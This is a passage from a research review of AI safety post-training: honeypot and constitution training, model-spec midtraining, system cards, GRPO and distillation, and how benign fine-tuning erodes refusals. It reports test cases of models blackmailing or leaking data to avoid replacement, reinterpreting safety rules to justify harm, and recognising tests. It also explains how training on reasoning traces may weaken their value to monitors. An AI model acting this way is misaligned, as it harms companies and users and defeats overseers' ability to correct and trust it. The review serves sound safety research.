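| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone helped surprisingly little, although every example showed the model resisting a temptation much like those in the test. To get better reasoning, the researchers added an instruction about honesty, transparency and respect for rules when generating the responses, then deleted the instruction before training. In one response, the model could have gained by altering performance data. It explained that the performance measure was unfair but that changing the data would be falsification, and it planned to object through proper channels. These explanations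 appeared in the visible response because the researchers had turned off separate reasoning traces.

The advice data was much less like the test. The user, not the model, faced the dilemma, no tools were involved, and Claude only had to give thoughtful advice. Training on this data still matched the result of training on a honeypot dataset 28 times as large.

Training on honeypots greatly improved the test scores but did not reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit, which looked for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour in that audit. Anthropic had used honeypot data to train its released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Training on cases like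 the test can therefore hide a problem without fixing it.

Response quality mattered more than the choice of dilemmas. Claude wrote the advice data with reference to its constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. In a final step, Claude rewrote each response after comparing it with the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, nearly as high as with no added data. Skipping an earlier step that improved the prompts raised the rate only to 2%.

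Kutasov and colleagues take these results to mean that teaching a model why an action is right works better than only demonstrating the action. The results fit that explanation but do not rule out others, because a response with better reasons may also be clearer, more detailed or more consistent with the constitution, and any of these could have helped.

The same team also taught the constitution more directly. They trained a base model on generated documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well, then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. With a large, carefully made set of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was about blackmail, and many showed a character handling a difficult conversation calmly.

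Training on documents taught models the contents of the constitution better than training on chats containing the same information. The researchers suggest that this is because models already learn facts from documents in pretraining, while chats mostly teach them how to use what they have learned. They also checked whether the models had merely memorised the text, and found that those that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often. At least some of the content therefore seems to have affected behaviour.

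The team then continued with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, comparing a baseline with three versions that had first trained on the documents. Those three versions kept their advantage throughout the run. In another reinforcement learning experiment, the team kept the users' harmful requests the same but varied the system prompts and added descriptions of tools, which were never useful for the task. Honeypot scores then improved faster, by a small but significant amount.

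Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when other parts of its training reward cheating. They worked mainly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and the methods may need changes to work on other developers' models.

### Model-spec midtraining

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea of teaching reasons under more controlled conditions, using open models. It adds a stage between pretraining and post-training, called midtraining, in which models train on generated documents that discuss a model specification. This specification is a broader text that covers intended values as well as permitted outputs. The models then go through ordinary SFT on examples of the desired behaviour.

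Their first experiment used preferences about cheese. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats that stated preferences fitting either explanation, such as cream cheese over Brie. The two copies learned different values from these chats. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

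The researchers then studied agentic misalignment. In the test, the model manages a company's email, finds out that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The specification explained why fear of replacement can distort judgement and why good ends do not justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The SFT data contained only short chats, each with a single user message.

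| Model | Before the training | SFT with reasoning traces | Midtraining, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The middle column follows only the SFT stage of deliberative alignment, without reinforcement learning, so it does not show how OpenAI's full method would perform. The comparison also depends on the amount of SFT data, which Li and colleagues varied from 1,250 to 80,000 examples while holding the midtraining at 41 million tokens. On Qwen3-32B, midtraining achieved similar results with about a tenth as much SFT data containing traces. With the largest datasets, SFT with traces caught up, and both methods brought misalignment close to zero. For that model, the main benefit of midtraining was needing less SFT data, although a harder test might still show a difference between the methods.

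Midtraining followed by SFT without traces also did better than SFT with traces and no midtraining. This matters because researchers read traces to detect bad intentions. If developers train a model on good-looking traces, its own traces may become less reliable evidence of what drives its behaviour. Midtraining may let developers improve the model's reasoning without training on traces.

The clearest test of whether reasons matter compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One contained only the rules, another also explained the reasons behind them, and the third replaced the explanations with an equal length of more detailed rules. Adding either the reasons or the more detailed rules reduced misalignment compared with the core rules alone.

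The explanations were the most effective at preventing the model from reinterpreting its safety rules to justify a harmful action. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the more detailed rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. A plausible reason is that loopholes are easier to find in a rule's wording than in its stated purpose.

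Other researchers put material about AI behaviour into pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that later training weakened the effects of this material but did not remove them.

### How widely the results apply

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He was writing seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, and after deployed AI systems had attacked real people's computers.

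The two assessments are compatible. The experiments show that some training data can improve behaviour in situations quite unlike the training, while Lindsey says that this often does not happen in practice. Kutasov and colleagues themselves saw narrow improvements from honeypot data. They also found that a model answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap, which suggests that it had learned a description of Claude without fully applying it to itself.

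The favourable figures may also be somewhat optimistic. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their datasets and used the honeypot tests to judge which worked. With this approach, part of the best dataset's score may come from chance or quirks of the test, even if no test case appears in the training data. The separate audit reduces this concern, but it too covers a limited set of failures. Lindsey's judgement is a summary of experience and includes no rate to compare with theirs.

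### What system cards disclose

A system card is a developer's report on a model's training, abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has separate headings for safe completions, safe completions by agents and "Alignment Values Training", so OpenAI was still using safe completions to describe its models a year after GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) also has a section on safe completions, but its alignment chapter opens with tests of whether the models obey restrictions rather than with values training.

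The cards give far more space to test results than to training. In the Astra card, the chapter on data and training and the section on values training each take up about a page, while the chapter on monitoring the model runs to almost 30. A page leaves little room for the details that make the research papers informative, such as the amount of data, the reward formula and a comparison with a model trained another way.

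In a summary of the Astra results, OpenAI reports that the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol both at responding safely to harmful requests and at avoiding needless refusals. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from safe-completion training, because the models differ in other ways too.

Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and how a honeypot test related to the training. This matters because, as the Anthropic experiments show, a good honeypot score means much less if the model has trained on similar honeypots. OpenAI also acknowledged in the revision that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

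OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November and covers safety training under safeguards, alongside measures such as security controls and protection against jailbreaks. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the seven main findings from the card's safety overview. One is that OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the models became easier to jailbreak. Another is that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, which makes good test results harder to trust.

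None of the seven findings names a training method. The finding on refusals reports a weakness and an adjustment by OpenAI, but not the cause of the weakness or the size of the adjustment. Readers of the overview therefore cannot tell whether the weakness came from the safety training or from another part of post-training.

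## Where released models put safety training

It is hard to find a released model whose developer describes the separate safety stage that ends the textbook pipeline. Meta trained a safety reward model for Llama 2, then used it in the same reinforcement learning as the helpfulness reward. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) mixed safety prompts into the rest of the training data for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. OpenAI trained GPT-5 for safety in both SFT and reinforcement learning. In 2026, several developers began training specialist models and combining them into one, sometimes with safety as one of the specialities.

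Lambert and Timbers outline about a dozen recipes, from InstructGPT to models released in June 2026, and mention safety only for Llama 2. Their notes are brief, so the other developers may also have used safety training, but the omission suggests that safety rarely distinguishes one stage from the next.

Some three-stage recipes do not end with safety training. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes small models for phones and laptops, trained in three stages: SFT, preference optimisation and model merging. Merging combines the weights of existing checkpoints, so any refusals in the finished model must come from earlier training.

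| Model | Order of post-training | Where safety enters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (2023) | SFT, then rounds of rejection sampling and PPO | demonstrations in SFT, then a separate reward model |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | safety prompts mixed with the others |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | SFT, reasoning RL, SFT on selected responses, final RL | not given in Lambert and Timbers' outline |
| GPT-5 (2025) | includes SFT and RL | both |
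| LFM2 (2025) | SFT, preference optimisation, merging | not in the last stage |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | SFT, DPO, RLVR | 4.0% of SFT examples and 5.9% of preference pairs |

In rejection sampling, the model writes several responses to a prompt and trains further on the one that scores highest. DeepSeek-R1's final round of reinforcement learning (RL) would be a natural place for safety training, but the outline does not include that round's reward criteria.

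### Safety as a share of the data

Olmo 3 is the easiest of these models to check, because Ettinger and colleagues published the size of every dataset. Its safety prompts come from three collections, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, and Ai2 had already used most of the prompts for Tülu 3.

| Training data | Safety | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B, SFT examples | 89,642 | 2,268,468 | 4.0% |
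| Think 7B, DPO pairs | 11,881 | 200,000 | 5.9% |
| Instruct, SFT examples | 110,295 | 2,152,112 | 5.1% |
| Instruct, DPO pairs | 26,671 | 259,922 | 10.3% |

These are shares of examples. The share of tokens in the Think data is probably smaller, because reasoning traces for mathematics and programming tend to be long.

"Safety data" also means something different in each stage. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the responses to the safety prompts, so Olmo 3 Think learned to refuse by imitating another company's model. For DPO, the chosen response was the one from the larger Qwen3 model, and the team describes no check that it was also the safer one. Kumar and colleagues found that most chosen responses in a widely used safety dataset were unsafe, so the 5.9% of prompts that are about safety may not all yield pairs that teach it.

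The reinforcement learning stage has no safety domain. Its 104,869 prompts cover precise instruction following (28.8%), mathematics (28.8%), coding (22.0%) and general chat (20.4%). The chat prompts may include a few about safety, since a third of them come from Tülu 3's SFT data, but the chat judge scores the general quality of a response rather than its safety in particular.

A training stage without safety data can still change how safely a model behaves. Ai2 released Olmo 3 Think 32B after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued training on the same data to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The model's score on Ai2's safety benchmarks rose from 68.8 to 83.6. The reason is unclear, and the share of safety data in each stage would not alone have predicted the increase.

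### Reinforcement learning with answers a program can check

In RLVR, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program marks each one. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each answer with the others in its group. In Olmo 3's version, the advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's average:

A_i = r_i − average(r_1, …, r_G)

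where G is the number of answers in the group. Suppose the question is 17 × 6 and the model writes four answers, one of them correct. The average reward is 0.25.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage in Olmo 3 | Advantage in original GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 92 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 107 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 112 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token in an answer, including its reasoning trace, receives that answer's advantage. The update makes the tokens of the first answer more probable and those of the other three less probable. If three of the four answers were correct, each correct answer would get +0.25 and the wrong one −0.75, so a rare success or failure affects the update most.

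The original algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is 0.43 here. Ettinger and colleagues left this step out because it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. If all four answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The team discards such groups and draws new prompts to keep the batch full.

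To stop a single batch from changing the model too much, the algorithm divides each token's current probability by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and sets limits on this ratio. If the upper limit is 1.25, a correct answer stops pushing up a token's probability once that token has become 25% more probable. Olmo 3 uses a looser limit for increases than for decreases and has no KL penalty.

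The same calculation works for safety if a judge supplies the reward. Suppose the model gives four responses to a harmful prompt, two refusals with a reward of 1 and two harmful answers with a reward of 0. Subtracting the average reward gives each refusal +0.5 and each harmful answer −0.5. Once the model refuses every time, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing more from that prompt. Developers therefore need harmful prompts that the model only sometimes refuses. They also need harmless prompts on which refusing earns a low reward, to discourage unnecessary refusals.

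### Why RLVR grew, and whether it replaced preferences

Lambert and Timbers date the change to DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, which made large-scale reinforcement learning the main part of the recipe and used SFT to collect and refine what the model had learned from it. A program can mark any number of new answers reliably without human labellers. The gains from reinforcement learning can also continue for a long time. Olmo 3's scores had stopped improving with more imitation and, on some tests, with more preference pairs, but additional reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 raised the score on one mathematics competition from 72.5 to 78.1 and on IFBench, a test of following unfamiliar instructions, from 47.6 to 68.1. The team stopped because it ran out of computing time, before performance had levelled off.

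The reinforcement learning stage needs a lot of computation but relatively little data. Olmo 3 Think has fewer than a twentieth as many prompts for reinforcement learning as for SFT, but the model writes several answers to each, averaging more than 10,000 tokens per answer. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ai2 used 20 machines to generate answers and 8 to train the model on them.

Ettinger and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning is effective enough for a developer to skip preference training. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Think model with 1,000 steps of RLVR, starting from either the SFT or the DPO checkpoint. The table gives average scores on ten benchmarks.

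| | Without DPO | With DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Without RLVR | 70.1 | 72.7 |
| With RLVR | 71.9 | 74.1 |

DPO adds 2.6 points without RLVR and 2.2 points with it, so the two stages mostly improve different things. One explanation is that DPO widens the range of problems the model can sometimes solve, and RLVR can then train it to solve them reliably. With up to 32 attempts per problem, the DPO checkpoint solved more competition problems than the SFT checkpoint.

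Each number comes from a single run, so the evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. A third of the gap between 71.9 and 74.1 comes from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Olmo's scores vary more between runs on GPQA than on any other benchmark in the suite. Skipping DPO made almost no difference on a logic test or on following instructions.

None of the ten benchmarks measures safety, so they could not show the effect of removing the safety pairs in the preference stage. A developer who drops that stage because reasoning scores barely fall without it would also drop those pairs.

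### Specialist teachers and one student

Training on many kinds of task at once can improve one skill while making another worse, which Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls a "see-saw" effect. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a related problem in its RLVR stage, which covers 15 kinds of task. As the number of kinds grew, each contributed fewer examples to a batch and its training signal weakened. Lambert and Timbers add an organisational reason for training specialists separately, which is that different teams can work in parallel.

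Such conflicts are not inevitable. Ettinger and colleagues found that training on instruction following alone lowered Olmo 3's chat score, while training on all four domains together improved instruction following and kept the chat score high. But Olmo 3 was trained on far fewer domains than Nemotron 3 Ultra.

The solution that spread in 2026 is multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities. It is on-policy when the student trains on its own responses and off-policy when the responses come from elsewhere. The procedure has four steps.

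1. The developers train a separate teacher for each domain, usually with SFT and then reinforcement learning.
2. The student, which has been through general training, writes a response to a prompt.
3. The teacher for that prompt's domain computes how probable it finds each token of the student's response.
4. The training algorithm moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a model with more than ten teachers, the loss is

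loss = Σ w_i · KL(π ‖ T_i)

where π is the student, T_i is teacher i and w_i is that teacher's weight. The KL term is the same quantity as in the KL penalty, with a teacher in place of the reference model. For each token, the training signal is log [ T(token) / π(token) ], which is positive if the teacher finds the token more probable than the student does.

The table uses invented probabilities to show how this could teach a refusal. The student has been given a harmful prompt and is about to write its first token, and the teacher has had safety training.

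| Next token | Student | Teacher | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.50 | 0.05 | −2.30 |
| "I", as in "I can't" | 0.30 | 0.85 | +1.04 |
| anything else | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.69 |

The signals average −0.98 when weighted by the student's probabilities, so the KL divergence at this position is 0.98. GRPO would give every token in the response the same advantage, whereas distillation gives each token a separate signal and can locate the mistake at the word "Sure".

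DeepSeek compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Comparing them only for the token the student wrote takes less compute, but the resulting estimate is noisy and often makes training unstable.

Other developers have changed the formula. Xiaomi adds the advantage from an ordinary reward to the teacher's signal, whereas the model in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) learns from the teachers alone. *Micius-Flash* (2026) reverses the KL term, weighting each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. In the example, this would put most of the weight on the student's failure to write "I" rather than on its tendency to write "Sure". In the second round of distillation in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA kept the signal from falling below about −0.22 to keep training stable.

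Xiaomi's student model scored higher than the best teacher on eight of 12 benchmarks. Its largest shortfall was 6.3 points, on a web search test. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, although the best teacher for that test was the student's starting checkpoint. Distillation may therefore weaken an ability even when the teacher for it is a copy of the student.

Simpler methods may achieve much of the same result. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, merging weights alone closed 67% of the gap between the base model and the teachers, although DeepSeek argues that distillation avoids the performance loss that often comes with merging. The study also cites work in which carefully tuned off-policy distillation matched the on-policy method.

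DeepSeek V3.2 used responses from six specialists as SFT data, then applied reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks. Its successor, V4, replaced the reinforcement learning step with distillation. Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1, all from the first half of 2026, do not combine specialists in this way.

### Whether a teacher covers safety

Reports on the three best-known models with this design differ in how much they disclose about safety.

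| Model | SFT | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2-Flash | no safety data named | safety judged against rubrics | safety among the teachers' domains |
| DeepSeek-V4 | none named | none named | none named |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | about 135,000 examples | safety is one of 15 kinds of task | no safety teacher in Lambert and Timbers' outline |

Xiaomi explains most clearly where it put safety training, listing safety alignment among the domains in which it trained teacher models, alongside mathematics, general reasoning and work as an agent. A strong language model scores responses for safety against detailed rubrics and reference answers, and the teacher learns from those scores. However, none of the 12 benchmarks in Xiaomi's comparison of the student before and after distillation measures safety, so the comparison does not show how much of the teacher's safety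 behaviour the student acquired.

NVIDIA discloses more about the data. For SFT, it kept 45,000 English safety examples from an earlier model. Each prompt came with a rule for how to respond, and the responses include reasoning about safety guidelines, much as in deliberative alignment. NVIDIA then translated the examples into six languages, translated them back into English, and discarded the 10% to 15% in each language whose meaning had changed too much. The final set has 15,000 examples per translated language.

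According to Lambert and Timbers, Nemotron 3 Ultra's teachers cover reasoning, coding, mathematics and agents. In areas without a specialist, the checkpoint from the RLVR stage acts as the teacher. If safety is one of those areas, distillation would aim to preserve what the model had already learned about it, not to improve it. Xiaomi's result for creative writing suggests that distillation does not always preserve earlier learning.

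In its introduction, *DeepSeek-V4* lists mathematics, coding, agents and instruction following as examples of its teachers' domains. Neither the introduction nor the post-training chapter mentions a safety teacher, reward or test. DeepSeek may still have done safety training. For tasks that a program cannot check, it uses a model to judge responses against rubrics, some of which may cover safety.

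NVIDIA's later Nemotron 3.5 Super has an "alignment teacher" that supplies 30% of the distillation data; the rest is mainly images and video. "Alignment" here could equally mean refusals, chat quality or instruction following. The smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning skips this distillation stage.

### Reasons for each placement

A separate safety reward, as in Llama 2, lets developers see and adjust the balance between safety and helpfulness. But it requires training an additional model and setting a rule for which reward to use on each prompt.

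Mixing safety prompts into existing data is simpler, and the model learns when to refuse while learning to answer ordinary requests, but the safety prompts take up part of the training run. When Ettinger and colleagues tested mixtures for Olmo 3 Instruct, adding safety examples lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.0 and the average over eight benchmarks from 29.0 to 27.0. In the same kind of test for the Think model, the average rose from 39.2 to 40.9, mostly because the chat score improved. Safety examples make up a much smaller share of the final mixtures, so any loss in other scores is probably smaller there.

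Neither comparison included a safety benchmark. A team that chose its mixture from these scores alone would see where safety data lowered other scores but not whether it made the model safer, and would tend to include too little. Ai2 kept some data from every category it tested, which limits this problem.

Training for safety in both SFT and reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, has a stronger theoretical case. SFT can show the model responses it would rarely write by itself. But as Zhao and colleagues explain, only on-policy training works directly on the situations that the model's own responses lead to. For example, a model needs to learn how to stop after it has begun a harmful answer, and a set of clean refusals contains no examples of this.

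*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) supports this argument with a test of distillation. The teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, had learned safety during pretraining, while the student, SmolLM2-1.7B, had ordinary pretraining. When the student trained on its own responses, it became almost as resistant to attacks as the teacher and remained about as useful as before. When it trained on the teacher's responses, it could be less robust than a version of the student with ordinary safety post-training. Both models are small, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

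If safety training is the final round of reinforcement learning, no later stage can undo it, which matters if further training weakens refusals. The model's other abilities are also in place by then, so the developer can test the model on the kinds of task it will do. But safety training this late could damage those abilities, with no stage left to repair them.

A specialist safety teacher lets a safety team work independently and replace that teacher without repeating the whole pipeline. The weak point is how prompts are assigned. In Solar Open 2 and Micius-Flash, each prompt goes to a single teacher. If a request for malicious code goes to the coding teacher, the student learns to respond as that teacher would, with no influence from the safety teacher. Developers can avoid this by sending all harmful requests to the safety teacher or by giving every teacher some safety training. The first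 option depends on reliably recognising harmful requests, including disguised ones.

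## What later training does to earlier training

Researchers have known since 2023 that later training can undo earlier safety training. In experiments from 2026, some safety training survived almost intact, while some disappeared after further training on a hundred harmless examples.

### Harmless data can weaken refusals

By 2023, outsiders could continue training a finished assistant, because Meta had released the weights of its Llama models and OpenAI was letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on even common, harmless datasets could weaken a model's safety training, though less than fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data did.

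The finding also holds for newer models. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For most, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In 84 versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

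The effect on refusals depended heavily on the kind of data. In the main experiment, which had 21 runs per dataset, training on the general instructions in Alpaca weakened refusals in every run. Dolly, a similar dataset, did so in 18 runs, and a set of programming instructions did so in 15. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions almost never had this effect. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, which became 23 to 35 points more compliant after training on the mathematics problems in GSM8K.

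Llama 3.1 8B normally refuses to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began its answer with advice to research the bank's security. After the same amount of training on GSM8K, it still refused. A plausible reason is that Alpaca teaches the model to carry out any instruction at once, while GSM8K's mathematics problems look little like requests for help with a crime.

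In contrast, *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that the same Llama model became substantially less safe after LoRA training on GSM8K. Cao and colleagues trained for only 200 steps and adapted only the attention layers, so training for longer or adapting more layers might do more damage. Chance also affects the results. Three runs with the same model and dataset typically differed by about 5 points in harmful compliance, and in one case by 26.

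Fine-tuning all of a model's weights can weaken its safety training even with very little data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and its unsafe rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples but reached 44.8% after 5,000.

The training on all the weights was aggressive, with five passes over the data, and it damaged other abilities as well as refusals. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 68.6 to 55.0. Qwen2.5 7B gives clearer evidence that refusals are especially fragile, because its unsafe rate rose by 56 points while its MMLU score fell by less than 5.

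Some researchers had blamed the damage to earlier safety training on a few unusual examples that push the weights against it. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with the safety training. This reduced the damage in most cases, but the unsafe rate still exceeded 52% every time.

### Whether the model forgets what is harmful

A model that stops refusing may have lost the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still tell them apart and answer anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained probes on each original chat model. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, in this case to predict whether a request is harmful. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions and measured how well the scores still separated the two kinds of request:

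separation = (average score, harmful − average score, harmless) / spread of the scores

At the last token of the user's request, all 138 versions had between 97% and 113% of the original separation, including a Ministral model that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The drop appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the chat template, where the model computes the first token of its answer. There, versions with weakened refusals kept a median of 38% of the original separation, compared with 87% for the others.

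The fine-tuned models therefore still encoded which requests were harmful, but their internal state on those requests at the start of the answer had moved towards the state that harmless requests produce. Half the separation between harmful and harmless requests at that position was gone after 25 of the 200 training steps. However, a probe shows only what information is present, not whether the model uses it.

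### Safety and helpfulness in both orders

These experiments all measure refusals in chat. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) studied agents, for which safety mostly means carrying out a legitimate request with care. In one task, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of the diabetes drug metformin without giving the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and saved it to the patient's record. After safety training, it asked the user to confirm the amount.

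The benchmark, ToolEmu, has 144 such tasks, in which one language model simulates the tools and another scores the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Plaut used four open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4. They scored poorly on safety from the start, because they tended to act at the first opportunity, so he trained them for safety before training them for helpfulness. He had expected them to start out safe and become less so with helpfulness training.

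The training data came from 27 models' attempts at the tasks. Each preference pair contained two attempts at the same task whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Plaut ran DPO with LoRA on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on both at once, and on one after the other in both orders. In the two-stage runs, the checkpoint from the first stage was the reference model for the second. He trained on half the tasks and tested on the other half, using a different judge to score the tests than the one that had labelled the training data.

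The table gives the average scores of the four models with β set to 0.05.

| Added training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.24 | 1.62 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Both at once | 2.13 | 1.67 |

To measure how much of the safety training survived, Plaut defines persistence as

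persistence = [ safety(S, then H) − safety(H only) ] / [ safety(S only) − safety(H only) ]

where S is safety training and H is helpfulness training. A value of 1 means that the helpfulness stage took nothing away, and 0 means that the model ended up no safer than if it had never had the safety stage. For Phi 4, the three safety scores were 2.39, 1.55 and 2.66, so persistence was 0.84 / 1.11, or 0.76.

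Across the four models, an average of 84% of the gain from safety training survived later helpfulness training, both with β at 0.05 and with β at 0.1. With the order reversed, only 11% and 4% of the helpfulness gain survived, respectively, and neither figure was clearly different from zero.

One possible explanation is that the helpfulness training was weak. Plaut doubts this but has not ruled it out, and the scores give it some support. Helpfulness training alone left average helpfulness at about 2.2, where it started, and training with so little effect would also erase little of what came before. It did raise helpfulness after safety training, from 1.48 to 1.62. The two orders also ended with similar scores, so having safety training mattered more than its place in the order.

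Across all the training runs, models that gained more in safety lost more in helpfulness. A straight line explains 77% of the variation, and training on both goals at once gave a result along the same line. An agent can get full marks on both by looking up the missing information before acting, so the tasks themselves don't force this trade-off. None of the trained models did as well as GPT-5.1, which scored about 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.3 for safety, even though its attempts were in the training data. Part of the reason may be that training on both goals used far fewer preference pairs.

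Plaut tested only one benchmark and one training algorithm, on models well behind the frontier, and has no explanation of the mechanism. He describes the result as a new line of analysis that does not contradict the work on chat models.

### Why agents and chat models can differ

DPO can also erode refusals, so the algorithm alone does not explain the difference. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained one-billion-parameter chat models with DPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. When a model's pretraining had ended with ordinary web text, the share of harmful requests it refused fell by 32 percentage points.

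A more likely reason is that Plaut's helpfulness data did not conflict with the earlier safety training, whereas general instruction data show the model answering every request straight away, which is the opposite of refusing. Helpfulness and safety scores in Plaut's data were almost uncorrelated across the attempts (R² = 0.01), so learning to prefer the more helpful attempt did not mean learning to prefer the riskier one. Both stages also used the same tasks, so the model kept practising in the situations where it had learned to be careful.

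Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, tested how much the choice of data matters. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on two objectives in succession, in both orders, using four datasets. They measured the share of test pairs for which the model favoured the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than before any of this training. A score of 50% means no overall change.

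| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | First objective's score after stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and Harmless | harmlessness | helpfulness | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| | helpfulness | harmlessness | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmlessness | helpfulness | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| | helpfulness | harmlessness | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity | coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
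| | coherence | verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| UltraFeedback | following instructions | honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| | honesty | following instructions | 82.4% | 84.1% |

With Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, the second stage undid part of the first, whichever objective was trained first. With PKU-SafeRLHF, the model stayed just as harmless after the second stage, probably because it had learned harmlessness much more strongly. The average gap between chosen and rejected responses had widened about 15 times as much as with Anthropic's data. With UltraFeedback, the second stage improved performance on the first objective. The two objectives overlap so much that training on instructions alone had already brought the honesty score to 84.3%.

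In both safety datasets, harmlessness survived helpfulness training better than helpfulness survived harmlessness training. Plaut found the same asymmetry in agents. But Bhandari and colleagues scored fixed pairs of responses rather than responses the model wrote, so their results do not show how often it would comply with a harmful request. A model that prefers the safer of two responses may also still be unsafe, since most of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF are unsafe.

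Bhandari and colleagues tested whether the second stage erased the first by pushing the weights in the opposite direction. In all eight cases, the two directions were almost exactly at right angles. This is evidence against direct opposition but shows little else, because any two unrelated directions among 84 million trainable weights would also be nearly perpendicular.

### The safety tax

Safety training can also damage what a model learned earlier, an effect researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. A 2025 paper by Huang, Hu and colleagues, cited by Plaut, applied the term "safety tax" to reasoning models and argued that safety training makes them "less reasonable".

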